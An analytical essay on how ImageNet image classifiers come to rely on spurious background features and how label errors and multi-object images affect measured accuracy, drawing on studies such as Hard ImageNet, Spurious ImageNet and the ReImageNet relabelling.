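The theorem's linear model differs greatly from an image classifier, but two theoretical papers from 2026 partly close this gap. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task that no linear classifier can solve, because the class depends on a combination of features. The spurious feature competes with the core features during training and eventually suppresses them. Its main theorem covers only the case where the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

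*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a network learns a shortcut more easily when the shortcut correlates more strongly with the label. But when the researchers replaced the bird labels in Waterbirds with labels for the background alone, the network at first learned the new labels more slowly than the original ones. This supports Qiao and Low's doubt about whether real spurious features are simpler.

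Although ImageNet has 1,000 classes, confusion between near-identical classes mostly involves two or a few at a time. Two classes together have up to 2,600 training images, so the worked example with 2,000 images is realistic in size.

The assumption of random errors fits much worse. ImageNet's errors are concentrated in certain classes and tend to involve things that look alike. Experiments with smaller datasets suggest that such errors behave differently from random ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tests a method that flags suspicious labels, removes those images and trains again. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a vision transformer's accuracy changed as follows:

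| Source of the wrong labels | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 19.3% | 90.6% | 98.1% |
| Random, 60% | 56.4% | 48.1% | 94.7% |
| Human annotators, one label per image | 12.3% | 91.0% | 95.6% |
| Human annotators, worst labels | 29.8% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

In every row, more than 95% of the removed images had wrong labels, and removing the same number of images at random made little difference. Wrong labels of either kind therefore reduced accuracy. But the retrained network did better even with 60% random noise than it did after the worst human errors were removed, probably because people tend to confuse the same classes in the same way, so a network can learn their mistakes as a rule and the method fails to flag them. These figures are for ordinary test images and don't show which features the networks used.

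It also matters which images within a class are mislabeled. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that little research has examined wrong labels and spurious features together. They test label errors that occur only in minority groups, such as waterbirds on land. An earlier method, designed to correct random label errors when spurious features are present, did much worse against these errors, even at a moderate overall noise level.

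The counting argument behind the theorem suggests why. Both solutions have to memorise wrong labels on images whose spurious feature agrees with the true class, so only wrong labels on the conflicting images change the difference in how much they memorise. In the example with 2,000 images, 40 wrong labels among the 200 conflicting ones reduce this difference from 200 to 120, as do 400 wrong labels spread over the whole set. A dataset with only 2% wrong labels can therefore favour the spurious feature as much as one with 20%. If more than half of the conflicting images have wrong labels, the spurious solution has less to memorise than the core solution, and training favours it even if its feature is no simpler than the core one.

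Some of ImageNet's errors could be of this kind. The ladybugs labelled "leaf beetle" would be an example if most correctly labelled ladybugs were photographed away from leaves, but neither audit of the animal classes checked whether they were.

Label errors on minority images also affect methods for countering spurious features. Many of these methods look for images with a high training loss, because these are assumed to be the informative exceptions. But wrongly labelled images also have a high loss, so the methods give them extra weight too, as Jo and colleagues point out. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) avoids this by using a small set of carefully labelled images to guide the weighting, so that almost all the wrongly labelled minority images receive a weight close to zero.

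The theorem doesn't apply directly to equivalent classes such as "laptop" and "notebook", because it assumes that core features separate the classes. Qiao and Low suggest treating inseparable classes as classes with label noise, but they admit that the analogy is incomplete. For two classes with the same meaning, the noise would be 50% and the difference in memorising would be zero. Their model would then contain no useful features, since random labels have no connection with the background either. ImageNet's labels aren't random in this sense, because the searches for the two words may have found slightly different pictures.

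The first derivation fits these classes better. It assumes only that the two sets of images differ in some incidental way that the network can detect, and needs no assumption about linear models, memorising or random errors. The two arguments also imply different effects from adding images. In the theorem, more images increase the penalty on the spurious solution and so favour the core features. With laptops and notebooks, more images would only let the classifier estimate more precisely how often each label appears with a white background.

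## Spurious features found in ImageNet classifiers

The example of white backgrounds behind notebook computers was invented. To find the spurious features that real ImageNet classifiers use, several groups of researchers have examined what the units inside a network respond to, or which images the network gets wrong. Most of their methods don't need bounding boxes, so they are a useful check on the M-TSI scores. The researchers found spurious features in hundreds of classes, and "space bar" is again one of the worst. But classifiers also rely strongly on spurious features in classes with no near-identical neighbour, and some of the apparent harm comes from images with two correct labels.

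### What the units of a network respond to

A ResNet-50 computes a class's score by multiplying the activation of each of 2,048 units by a weight for that class and adding up the results. Singla and Feizi picked the five units with the largest average contribution to a class's score and asked crowd workers what each one responds to. The workers saw the five images of the class that activate the unit most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the images altered to activate the unit even more. Five workers voted on each unit. If most of them thought it responded to the background or to a separate object, it counted as spurious for that class.

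The method uses an adversarially trained network, which is trained to withstand small pixel changes designed to mislead it. Units in such networks tend to respond to patterns people can recognise.

Singla and Feizi covered 232 classes, and *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000. The workers judged 630 of the resulting 5,000 class-unit pairs to be spurious, across 357 classes. The spurious features included water for "otter" and a flame in the dark for "lighter". One unit responds to flowers, so it is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

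Some of the votes were close. For "Alpine ibex", three workers thought a unit responded to the mountain and two thought it responded to the animal. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, point out a clearer inconsistency in "groom". Four of its five units respond to very similar images, yet the workers called three of them spurious and one core.

To avoid such duplicates, Neuhaus and colleagues looked at combinations of units instead. For each class, they used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the network's responses to the training images vary most. The class score exactly equals a constant plus one contribution from each direction. One direction for "hummingbird" measured the presence of a bird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the training images.

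They also used a stricter test for spurious features, which started from a plain grey image and altered its pixels to increase the contribution of one direction. If the resulting image shows a feeder but no bird, and the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that classification. One researcher inspected ten directions for every class, and a second checked the findings. The two agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

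Neither catalogue is complete. The earlier one lists no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues chose from their own for further tests.

### Images with and without the feature

Wang and colleagues used their spurious units to rank the images within each class. The spuriosity of an image is

spuriosity = average of (*r*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) ÷ *σ*ᵢ over the class's spurious units *i*,

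where *r*ᵢ is the unit's activation for this image, and *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation over the class. Otters in water get high values, and otters on land get low ones.

The "spurious gap" of a class is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked. All 89 models in the study had 10% to 30% lower accuracy on the low-ranked images. Because every image is an unaltered photograph, the result can't come from black squares or added noise. The two sets of images may differ in other ways, though. For example, an otter on land may also be further away or in an unusual pose.

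CLIP models that had not been trained on ImageNet, which are the same kind as OpenCLIP, performed best relative to their accuracy. They did better on low-ranked images than their accuracy on high-ranked ones would predict. This advantage shrank considerably when they were given a new final layer trained on ImageNet, even though the rest of the network stayed the same. Something in ImageNet therefore seems to encourage reliance on spurious features. It could be the labels or the choice of photographs, since the new layer was trained on both.

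The gaps varied much more between classes than between models, and any two models tended to have large gaps in the same classes (an average correlation of 0.69). Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's biases depend far more on its training data than on how it is trained. The conclusion is plausible, but these two results support it less strongly than they seem to. With only ten images at each end, chance alone would give a class's gap a standard deviation of about 18 points if accuracy is around 80%. All 89 models were tested on the same images, so an image that is hard for every model would produce similar gaps in all of them.

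Another experiment avoids part of this problem by comparing each image with an altered copy of itself. The researchers removed the colour, texture or shape from the region that activates a unit and measured the change in accuracy, using 65 images for each of the 5,000 pairs. The effects on a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer correlated at 0.72. Two very different architectures thus depend on similar features, which supports the view that the data matter a great deal.

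### Features that belong to several classes

In 15.7% of the 357 classes, accuracy fell when the spurious feature was present, although it should normally fall when the feature is missing. The clearest example is "car wheel", for which the body of the car is a spurious feature. On average, the models' accuracy was 54.2% lower on the images where this feature was most prominent than on those where it was least prominent.

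Wang and colleagues call this "spurious feature collision". The car body is spurious for "car wheel" but core for "sports car" and the other car classes. If it adds 2 points to the score for "car wheel" and 5 to the score for "sports car", a car body in the image makes the model less likely to answer "car wheel", even though the model has learned to associate the two. Such conflicts are possible for many features, because 63.8% of the 630 spurious ones are core for some other class.

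The images involved often have more than one correct label. To check this, Wang and colleagues used the ReaL labels, in which Beyer and colleagues list all the correct classes for each validation image:

| Validation images | Share with several objects |
|---|---|
| All | 14% |
| Five classes with the most negative gaps, top 10% by spuriosity | 80% |
| The same five classes, bottom 10% by spuriosity | 8% |
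| Classes with gaps below −20%, images with high spuriosity | 42% |

Each class has 50 validation images, so the 80% and the 8% are about 20 and 2 images out of 25. These numbers are small and come from the five most extreme classes, but the difference is too large to be chance. The last row shows a weaker version of the same pattern in a wider group.

It seems more likely that the doubtful labels caused the feature collision, although Wang and colleagues suggest the opposite. The labelling procedure put photographs of whole cars under both "car wheel" and "sports car", and the network then learned to associate the car body with both labels, though more strongly with "sports car".

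A negative gap can therefore reflect the use of a single label per image more than any failure to recognise the object. If a photograph of a sports car is labelled "car wheel", a model that answers "sports car" is right about the photograph but gets no credit. Counting every correct class as a right answer would show how much of the drop in accuracy remains. Wang and colleagues used the ReaL labels to count objects, but their gaps measure agreement with the original labels.

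Feature collision can also cause genuine mistakes. Neuhaus and colleagues found that a jet of water is a feature of both "fireboat" and "fountain" but appears more often in the training images of "fireboat". As a result, models classify many fountains as fireboats, which is wrong because "fireboat" is not a second correct label for a fountain.

#### The features found with Clarify

The same ambiguity affects a list of 31 spurious features in *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024). The paper's software shows a user the validation images of a class, separated into those the model classified correctly and those it got wrong. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it". A CLIP model then splits the images by how well they match the user's phrase, and the user sees how well the split separates errors from correct answers.

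The researchers did the ImageNet annotation themselves. For "sliding door", the model recognised doors inside buildings but misclassified every sliding door on a car. They attribute this to a lack of cars in the class's training images. On average, the model classified only 21.1% of the images correctly on the harder side of their 31 splits.

Some of these errors may not be errors. A van with a sliding door is also a van, and "minivan" is an ImageNet class. The list also has a surprising number of classes that overlap with others. Tsipras and colleagues displayed ten pairs of easily confused classes on which a model did badly, and these pairs contain 19 different classes. By chance, fewer than one of the 19 should appear in a list of 31. Five do:

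| Class in the Clarify list | Feature | Overlapping class |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Monitor on a desk | Screen |
| Projectile | Rocket in a building | Missile |
| Breastplate | Museum display | Cuirass |
| Bathtub | Person | Tub |
| Ear | Green | Corn |

The method probably contributes to this overlap, because it looks for classes with many errors, and overlapping classes have many. This doesn't show that the overlap made the models rely on these features. A rocket in a building could be hard to classify because the model depends on an outdoor background, or because "missile" is an equally good answer.

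Lee and colleagues found that the model also did worse on the harder images in ImageNetV2, so the result is not a quirk of the particular validation images. It could still be an effect of the labels, because Recht and colleagues collected ImageNetV2 by the original procedure.

### Surroundings without the object

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) tested directly whether models rely on an object's surroundings by removing the object. The test covered the 15 classes whose five most important units had all turned out to be spurious: dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel. Space bar and puck also had two of the three highest M-TSI scores, so two methods that define "outside the object" differently agree on these classes.

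Crowd workers traced the outline of the object in 19,097 training images and 750 validation images. Five workers traced each validation image, and a majority vote decided each pixel. The researchers then removed the object by painting it grey, painting its whole bounding box grey, or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the image. They derived a separate box for each instance from the new outlines, so errors in ImageNet's own boxes couldn't affect the result.

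The models tested were a ResNet-50 and a DeiT, a small vision transformer. The standard DeiT still gave the original label for more than half of the images after each of the three kinds of removal, although it could choose from 1,000 classes. This was several times the rate for a comparison set of 20 more typical ImageNet classes.

They also gave both networks a new final layer that distinguishes only the 15 classes:

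| | Original image | Object grey | Box grey | Box covered with a neighbouring piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |

Random guessing would get about 7%. But these figures overstate the reliance on spurious features, because the model has to pick one of 15 labels and the original label may still fit best. For example, a snowy slope with a team of dogs but no sled fits "dog sled" better than "patio". The result with 1,000 classes is better evidence of this reliance.

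Painting over an object in grey can also leave a clue to what it was. A painted-over space bar becomes a grey rectangle below rows of keys, which looks much like a space bar. Covering the object with a neighbouring piece of the image avoids this, and it gave similar results across the 15 classes.

#### Photographs that never contained the object

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for unedited photographs that contain the spurious feature but not the object, such as a feeder without a hummingbird. For 100 of their features, they searched the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a collection separate from ImageNet, and selected 75 for each feature. Two people had to agree that the object was absent, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict the class anyway. The resulting 7,500 images form a test set called Spurious ImageNet.

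A spurious feature sometimes determines the prediction even when the image shows an object that has its own class. Models classify bees on a bird feeder as "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a "bee" class. They also classify graffiti as "freight car" and leaves as "koala".

The score for each class is the probability that a random validation image with the object gets a higher confidence for that class than a random image with only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1, and a model that can't tell the two kinds of image apart would get 0.5. The averages for three architectures depend heavily on the training data:

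| | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |

ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which the 1,000 classes come, has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A classifier trained on it has to distinguish a flag from a flagpole, whereas one trained on ImageNet-1k can treat the flag as a sign of a flagpole without penalty. The scores are consistent with the idea that a missing class encourages reliance on a spurious feature.

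But ImageNet-21k also has many more images, and a model can score high without a different class list. A large vision transformer first trained on captioned web images and then on ImageNet-1k scored 0.912, about the same as a similar model first trained on ImageNet-21k (0.914). Captions can also mention flags and feeders, so this comparison doesn't show whether the names or the extra images matter more.

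Returning to the 1,000 classes seems to undo part of the benefit, but not always. Neuhaus and colleagues write that Swin transformers also lose performance in this step, but their results show an improvement, with Swin-B rising from 0.808 to 0.877.

A model can score high and still make frequent mistakes, because the score compares confidence levels and doesn't count wrong answers. For "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting, the ConvNeXt-L with both kinds of training scored 0.93 but still answered "quill" for over 70% of the images without one. For "puck", it scored 0.69 and gave the wrong answer for every image. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the model never learned what a puck is. That may be too strong, since a score above 0.5 means that photographs with a puck tend to get higher confidence than those without. The higher confidence might come from the puck or from other differences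 between the two collections of photographs.

These error rates don't measure how often the models would fail on ordinary photographs, because the researchers selected images that had already fooled at least two classifiers. But the images do show that a spurious feature can be enough for a classifier to predict a class when the object itself is absent.

Harmful spurious features also don't require equivalent classes. Neuhaus and colleagues excluded pairs such as "notebook" and "laptop" as trivial cases of contamination in the dataset. They kept some classes that overlap with others, such as "bathtub", but hummingbirds and koalas have no second label. Because they excluded equivalent pairs, the study can't show whether such pairs make reliance on spurious features worse.

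### The size and position of the object

Moayeri and colleagues found that objects in the 15 hard classes usually take up less of the image than those in their comparison set and are less often near the centre. The standard test procedure resizes each photograph and keeps only a central square. This crop completely removed some objects in the hard classes, but never removed more than 25% of an object's area in the comparison set.

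If the cropped square no longer contains the puck, a model can only predict "puck" from the players and the ice. The label was correct for the original photograph but is wrong for the crop. Random crops during training can have the same effect, which trains the model to predict an absent object from its surroundings. Part of the problem with small objects is therefore a label problem caused by cropping rather than by the annotators.

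The newest of these studies varies size and position directly. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet's validation images, filled in the gaps with a program that generates plausible background, and pasted the objects back at different sizes. They placed each object in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or one from a random image. ConvNeXt-Base, the most accurate of their five main models, gets 85.9% on the original photographs. On the edited ones, it scored as follows:

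| Share of the image area | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |

When the object is in the centre, changing the background lowers accuracy by 12 points for the largest objects and 39 for the smallest. A model that used only the object would do equally well on both backgrounds. The object's position matters less than its size. Because each object appears at every size, the effect of size can't come from a difference between classes of small and large objects.

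A classifier that is more accurate on ordinary images can be less accurate on objects placed against random backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained with stronger data augmentation was four percentage points more accurate than a basic ResNet-50 on the original photographs, but ten points less accurate (36.4% against 46.6%) on the largest objects in the corner of a random background.

Unlike the other studies, this one depends on ImageNet's own bounding boxes. Fatima and colleagues compared the validation boxes with those from Grounding DINO, a newer detection model. The average overlap was 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was below 0.8 in 139 classes. If a box misses part of an object, that part stays in the background, where it can help the model classify the object on its original background and can mislead the model when a different object appears there.

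Images with several objects are probably a bigger problem. A photograph of a desk still shows the monitor and keyboard after the mouse is removed. If a small goldfish is then pasted onto the photograph, only "goldfish" counts as correct, though "monitor" would also be accurate. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that such secondary objects make the task harder. Some of the 39 points may therefore come from the choice of label rather than reliance on a spurious feature.

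The researchers also removed the objects from the validation images without replacing them and measured how often ConvNeXt-Base still predicted each class. It did so more often for classes with small or off-centre objects, but the correlation was rather weak. Object size clearly affects how much a model uses the background in a given image, but it explains little of the difference between classes. Patios and howler monkeys are in Hard ImageNet even though they are fairly large. Moayeri and colleagues suspect this is because patio furniture and dense leaves are very easy to recognise.

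### What could explain "space bar"

The M-TSI scores for "space bar" had three possible causes: the bar's small size, the keys around it and the class's overlap with the keyboard classes. The newer evidence only partly separates these causes.

Moayeri and colleagues emphasise the space bar's shape more than its size. The bar is long and thin, so any square crop that contains all of it also contains a lot of keyboard. The experiment with pasted objects supports a general effect of size, but it is a poor guide to this case because it fits every object into a square. A space bar squeezed into a square would be hard to recognise on any background.

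There is better evidence that models rely on the surrounding keys. In one of the images that Moayeri and colleagues show, a GradCAM heatmap highlights the keys instead of the space bar. They point out that the keys take up more of the image and have more detail. The heatmap comes from the DeiT with only 15 classes, so this model relied on the keys even though it had no keyboard class to confuse with "space bar". The overlap between the two classes may still have had some influence, since only the final layer was new and the rest of the network had been trained on all 1,000 classes.

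Overlap should have a different effect, because the keys help no more than the bar in distinguishing "space bar" from the two keyboard classes. If overlap were the main cause, we would expect models to rely on both the keys and features that are more common under one of the three labels, such as a close-up view.

The computer mouse that Lee and colleagues list for "space bar" could be one of them. Their list doesn't specify whether the mouse makes the images easier or harder to classify, but the software's questions are about images that the model often gets wrong, so it probably makes them harder. A photograph with a mouse is likely to show a whole desk, so "computer keyboard" and "mouse" would also be correct answers, and the mouse would mainly be a sign that the image has several correct labels. If the model instead does better when a mouse is present, it is using the mouse as evidence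 for "space bar", much as it uses a feeder as evidence for "hummingbird".

One could test this without training a new model by using Wang and colleagues' rankings to sort the "space bar" images by how prominent the other keys are, then comparing accuracy at the two ends. If accuracy rises with more visible keys, the keys are helping the model recognize the class. If it falls and the wrong answers are mostly "computer keyboard" or "typewriter keyboard", the problem is overlap between the classes. Testing whether that overlap caused the model to rely on the keys in the first place would require training two networks on the same photographs, one with separate keyboard classes and one with a single class for all of them, and comparing how much each depends on the bar.

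## What corrected labels show about accuracy and generalisation

Correcting the labels of ImageNet's validation images raises the measured accuracy of models that never trained on ImageNet's labels by several points, but barely raises it for models that did. This is probably because the models trained on those labels have learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including some of its mistakes. But these habits aren't necessarily spurious features, and much of the difference comes from images with several objects, where the habit is only about which object to name. Label errors also affect the newer test sets used to measure generalisation, although the published estimate of how many there are depends on a doubtful assumption.

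### Accepting every correct label

In 2020, Beyer and colleagues introduced ReaL accuracy (from "reassessed labels"), which counts an answer as correct if it matches any of the image's correct labels.

To collect these labels, they used six image classifiers to propose candidates for the whole validation set. Together, these models had proposed 97% of the labels that experts gave to 256 sample images. If all the models agreed with the ImageNet label, the researchers kept it without checking. For the other 24,889 images, five crowd workers saw up to eight candidates side by side and judged whether each was present. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers discarded the remaining 3,163 images because none of their candidate labels was accepted.

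ReaL accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem of equivalent classes, because the list for an image may contain "laptop" but not "notebook". *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* and Volkov and colleagues therefore extend the list. If *L*ᵢ is the set of correct labels for image *i* and *E* is a list of equivalent pairs, the extended set is

*L*′ᵢ = *L*ᵢ ∪ {*b* : {*a*, *b*} ∈ *E* for some *a* ∈ *L*ᵢ}

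and the accuracy on a set of *n* images is

accuracy = (number of images whose prediction *p*ᵢ is in *L*′ᵢ) ÷ *n*.

Suppose a photograph labelled "laptop" shows a laptop on a desk, and the new labels are "laptop" and "desk". The extended set also contains "notebook". The three measures then treat a model's answer as follows:

| Answer | Top-1 | ReaL | ReaL with equivalent classes |
|---|---|---|---|
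| Laptop | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Desk | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Notebook | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Printer | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Images with many correct labels aren't much easier to classify than images with two, even though a prediction can match any of the labels. Volkov and colleagues report that EVA-02, the best supervised model in their comparison, gets 90.7% of the images with two labels right and 92.3% of those with six or more. Images with many labels tend to be cluttered scenes of small objects, which offsets the advantage of having more correct answers.

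Beyer and colleagues found early signs that models were learning quirks of ImageNet's original labels. Each extra point of top-1 accuracy on those labels came with 0.86 points of accuracy on the corrected ReaL labels among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

They also calculated how often a model would match the ImageNet label if it picked one of the correct labels at random. For "desktop computer" this was 29.9%, because most of the images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two of the strongest models matched the label 71.1% of the time. A model could achieve this for one class by always choosing "desktop computer" over "monitor", but it would then do badly on "monitor". The best models beat random choice across 253 ambiguous classes, so they must have used some information about which label ImageNet had attached. Some of this information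 could be harmless, for example if the object that the ImageNet team searched for is usually the most prominent one.

### The mistakes that remain

Once a measure accepts several labels, the remaining errors are few enough to inspect. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, did this for a large vision transformer with a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. On a subset of about 20,000 validation images that experts had already checked for additional correct labels, the model made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed all of them and decided that 298, or 44%, were correct, unclear or due to a faulty label. They sorted the other 378 into four groups:

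| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained confusion | 64.0% | A wall clock classified as a sundial |
| Similar object with no class of its own | 14.3% | A chinchilla classified as a hamster |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | A monitor and mouse classified as a desktop computer that isn't there |
| Unusual example of the class | 7.9% | A stove classified as a hamper |

Spurious correlations account for 52 of the model's mistakes, or fewer than 3 in every 1,000 images it classified. This count is a poor measure of how much the model relies on spurious features, because it includes only the cases where they led to a wrong answer. On ImageNet's own validation set, spurious features mostly help. For example, a model that recognises a space bar by the keys around it gets the right answer, so the image isn't counted.

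*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) replaced the panel with a program and applied it to 962 models. The program checks each error for possible explanations in order of increasing severity and accepts the first that fits. It looks first for overlapping classes and missing labels, then for confusion within 161 groups of similar classes, and finally for spurious correlations. It counts any remaining errors as unexplained failures.

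Missing labels accounted for up to 60% of top-1 errors. For the best models, spurious correlations accounted for up to 15% of the errors on manufactured objects that remained after label correction. This share rises as models become more accurate, but the number of such errors may not, because the total falls.

The program detects spurious correlations poorly. It identified only 7 of the 52 cases that the panel had found. It puts an error in this category only if the wrong answer and a correct label are classes that often occur together, such as "ski" and "ski mask". It would probably miss a bee on a bird feeder that a model classifies as a hummingbird, because ImageNet has no class for bird feeders and bees seldom appear with hummingbirds. Its results are more reliable for label faults and fine-grained confusions, since it agreed with the panel on 192 of 242 fine-grained cases.

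### Relabelling all 50,000 images

The most thorough correction so far is ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues published in August 2026. Seven trained annotators relabelled the whole validation set and drew new boxes. The researchers divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes so that annotators would see easily confused classes together.

Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its images, consulted sources such as Wikipedia and iNaturalist, and wrote a working definition of each class. The definitions describe what the images show, even where this differs from WordNet. For example, WordNet defines "ear" as a spike of grain, but most of the pictures show corn. The annotator then labelled the images one at a time. For each image, they saw boxes proposed by an object detector and the 20 classes OpenCLIP rated most likely, and could accept, edit or ignore these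 suggestions.

At first, annotators were supposed to label every visible object. This was unworkable because the labels depended on how far each annotator zoomed in. In a photograph of a hot-air balloon, someone might find a minivan a few dozen pixels wide. Annotators now label only objects that stand out at first glance. They also mark special cases, such as toys, drawings, reflections, and objects that can be identified only by reading text.

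The new labels compare with the old ones as follows:

| New labels | Old label | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class | Correct | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One class | Wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes | Among them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several classes | Not among them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class | Wrong | 1,886 | 3.8% |

2,763 + 1,387 + 1,886 = 6,036 images have wrong labels, or about 12% of the 50,000. Images with several classes make up 33.3%.

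Both numbers depend on the annotation rules. Under WordNet's definitions, more than 12% of the labels would probably be wrong, because the annotators preferred to rename a class rather than reject its images. The 33.3% is more than twice the 14.9% in Beyer and colleagues' labels, which Volkov and colleagues attribute to their originally exhaustive approach.

ReImageNet also has errors. Its annotators are not wildlife experts, and a second round of checking was still under way at publication, although the researchers expected it to lead to only minor changes.

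### Which models gain

Volkov and colleagues compared ten models on the 48,114 images that contain at least one ImageNet class. The multimodal large language models (MLLMs) describe the main object in free text, and a text encoder matches this to the closest class name. The SigLIP models are vision-language models (VLMs), like OpenCLIP. The last four models use ImageNet's training labels. DINOv3 was trained on unlabelled images, but here it classifies each image by the ImageNet labels of the 11 most similar training images.

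In the last two columns, "disputed" means that the new labels don't include the old one:

| | Old labels | New labels | Disputed, one class | Disputed, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (MLLM) | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-VL (MLLM) | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 4 (MLLM) | 69.5% | 74.9% | 45.9% | 42.3% |
| SigLIP (VLM) | 84.9% | 87.9% | 43.7% | 37.1% |
| SigLIP 2 (VLM) | 85.8% | 88.4% | 43.0% | 36.6% |
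| SigLIP 2 giant (VLM) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% | 35.3% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 35.9% | 30.1% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 36.3% | 31.9% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% | 29.8% |

The MLLMs gain 5 to 6 points and the VLMs 2 to 3, but the four models that use ImageNet's labels gain at most 1.2. EVA-02 gains 0.05. On the disputed images, these four do worse than every MLLM and VLM.

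The new labels eliminate 17% to 21% of the errors of each MLLM and VLM, compared with 0.6% to 9% for the other models. Having more errors to correct doesn't explain this difference, because SigLIP 2 giant gains nearly twice as much as DINOv3 from almost the same starting accuracy.

Volkov and colleagues conclude that models less reliant on supervised training are more sensitive to label quality. In other words, a supervised model has learned to reproduce ImageNet's labels, including the wrong ones, so it loses points when those are corrected.

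#### What models answer when the old label is wrong

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, an earlier study by the same group from March 2026, found the same pattern on 625 classes. MLLMs gained 6.0 to 10.8 points, VLMs 3.0 to 4.1, and supervised models between −0.1 and 1.4. Its results also include the share of images on which each model was right by both sets of labels. This makes it possible to work out how often a model repeated the old label on the 2,972 disputed images:

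| | Old label | New label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| DINOv3, by training labels | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| SigLIP 2 giant | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| DINOv3, by class names | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30% | 39% | 31% |

On images whose labels were corrected, EVA-02 repeats the original label about twice as often as it gives the new one. SigLIP 2 giant, which didn't train on ImageNet's labels, still repeats the original label on nearly half of these images. Many wrong labels name something that resembles the object, such as a related animal, so a model can make the same mistake without learning it from ImageNet. Learning from ImageNet's labels can explain only the difference between the model families, roughly 6 to 30 points, and general differences in ability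 may account for part of that.

The two DINOv3 rows come closest to a controlled comparison. Both versions learned without labels how to represent images. The one that matches images to class names gains 4.1 points from the new labels, while the one that looks up ImageNet's training labels gains only 1.4. The second version is also a much larger network, so the labels aren't the only difference between them.

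#### Naming a different object

GPT-4o's gain of 6.0 points came entirely from images whose old label was correct but incomplete and from the 1,345 images with no ImageNet class, on which the March study counts every answer as correct. Replacing wrong labels made practically no difference to its score, because on the disputed images GPT-4o gave the old label and the new label almost equally often. ReImageNet leaves out images with no ImageNet class, which may be one reason why its gains are somewhat smaller.

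With the corrected labels, EVA-02 lost about 3 points on the disputed images and regained them in the other two groups, so the changes cancelled out in its overall score.

Much of the difference between the families thus concerns images with several objects. The open-ended instructions in both studies tell an MLLM to identify the dominant object, but ImageNet's label is often for a different one. A supervised model can learn from more than a million training examples which object ImageNet tends to label. If it answers "computer mouse" for a photograph of a desk, it has learned this labelling pattern, but it may still have recognised the mouse by its shape. The MLLMs' gain on such images is therefore evidence that supervised models learn the labelling pattern, but only weak evidence that they rely on spurious features.

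### How firm the pattern is

The size of the effect depends on who corrected the labels. Volkov and colleagues also tested their models on four earlier sets of corrected labels. One comes from Shankar and colleagues, who had experts review the predictions of about 70 models in 2020. Vasudevan and colleagues later built on that set. The table shows accuracy before and after each correction, but omits one set that covers only 5,440 images with suspected label errors. Accuracy after correction excludes images for which the annotators found no valid label.

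| Corrected labels | Images | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 71.2% → 78.2% | 90.7% → 96.3% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 71.3% → 77.5% | 90.7% → 91.4% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 71.3% → 73.9% | 90.8% → 84.7% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 71.3% → 77.6% | 90.7% → 91.4% |

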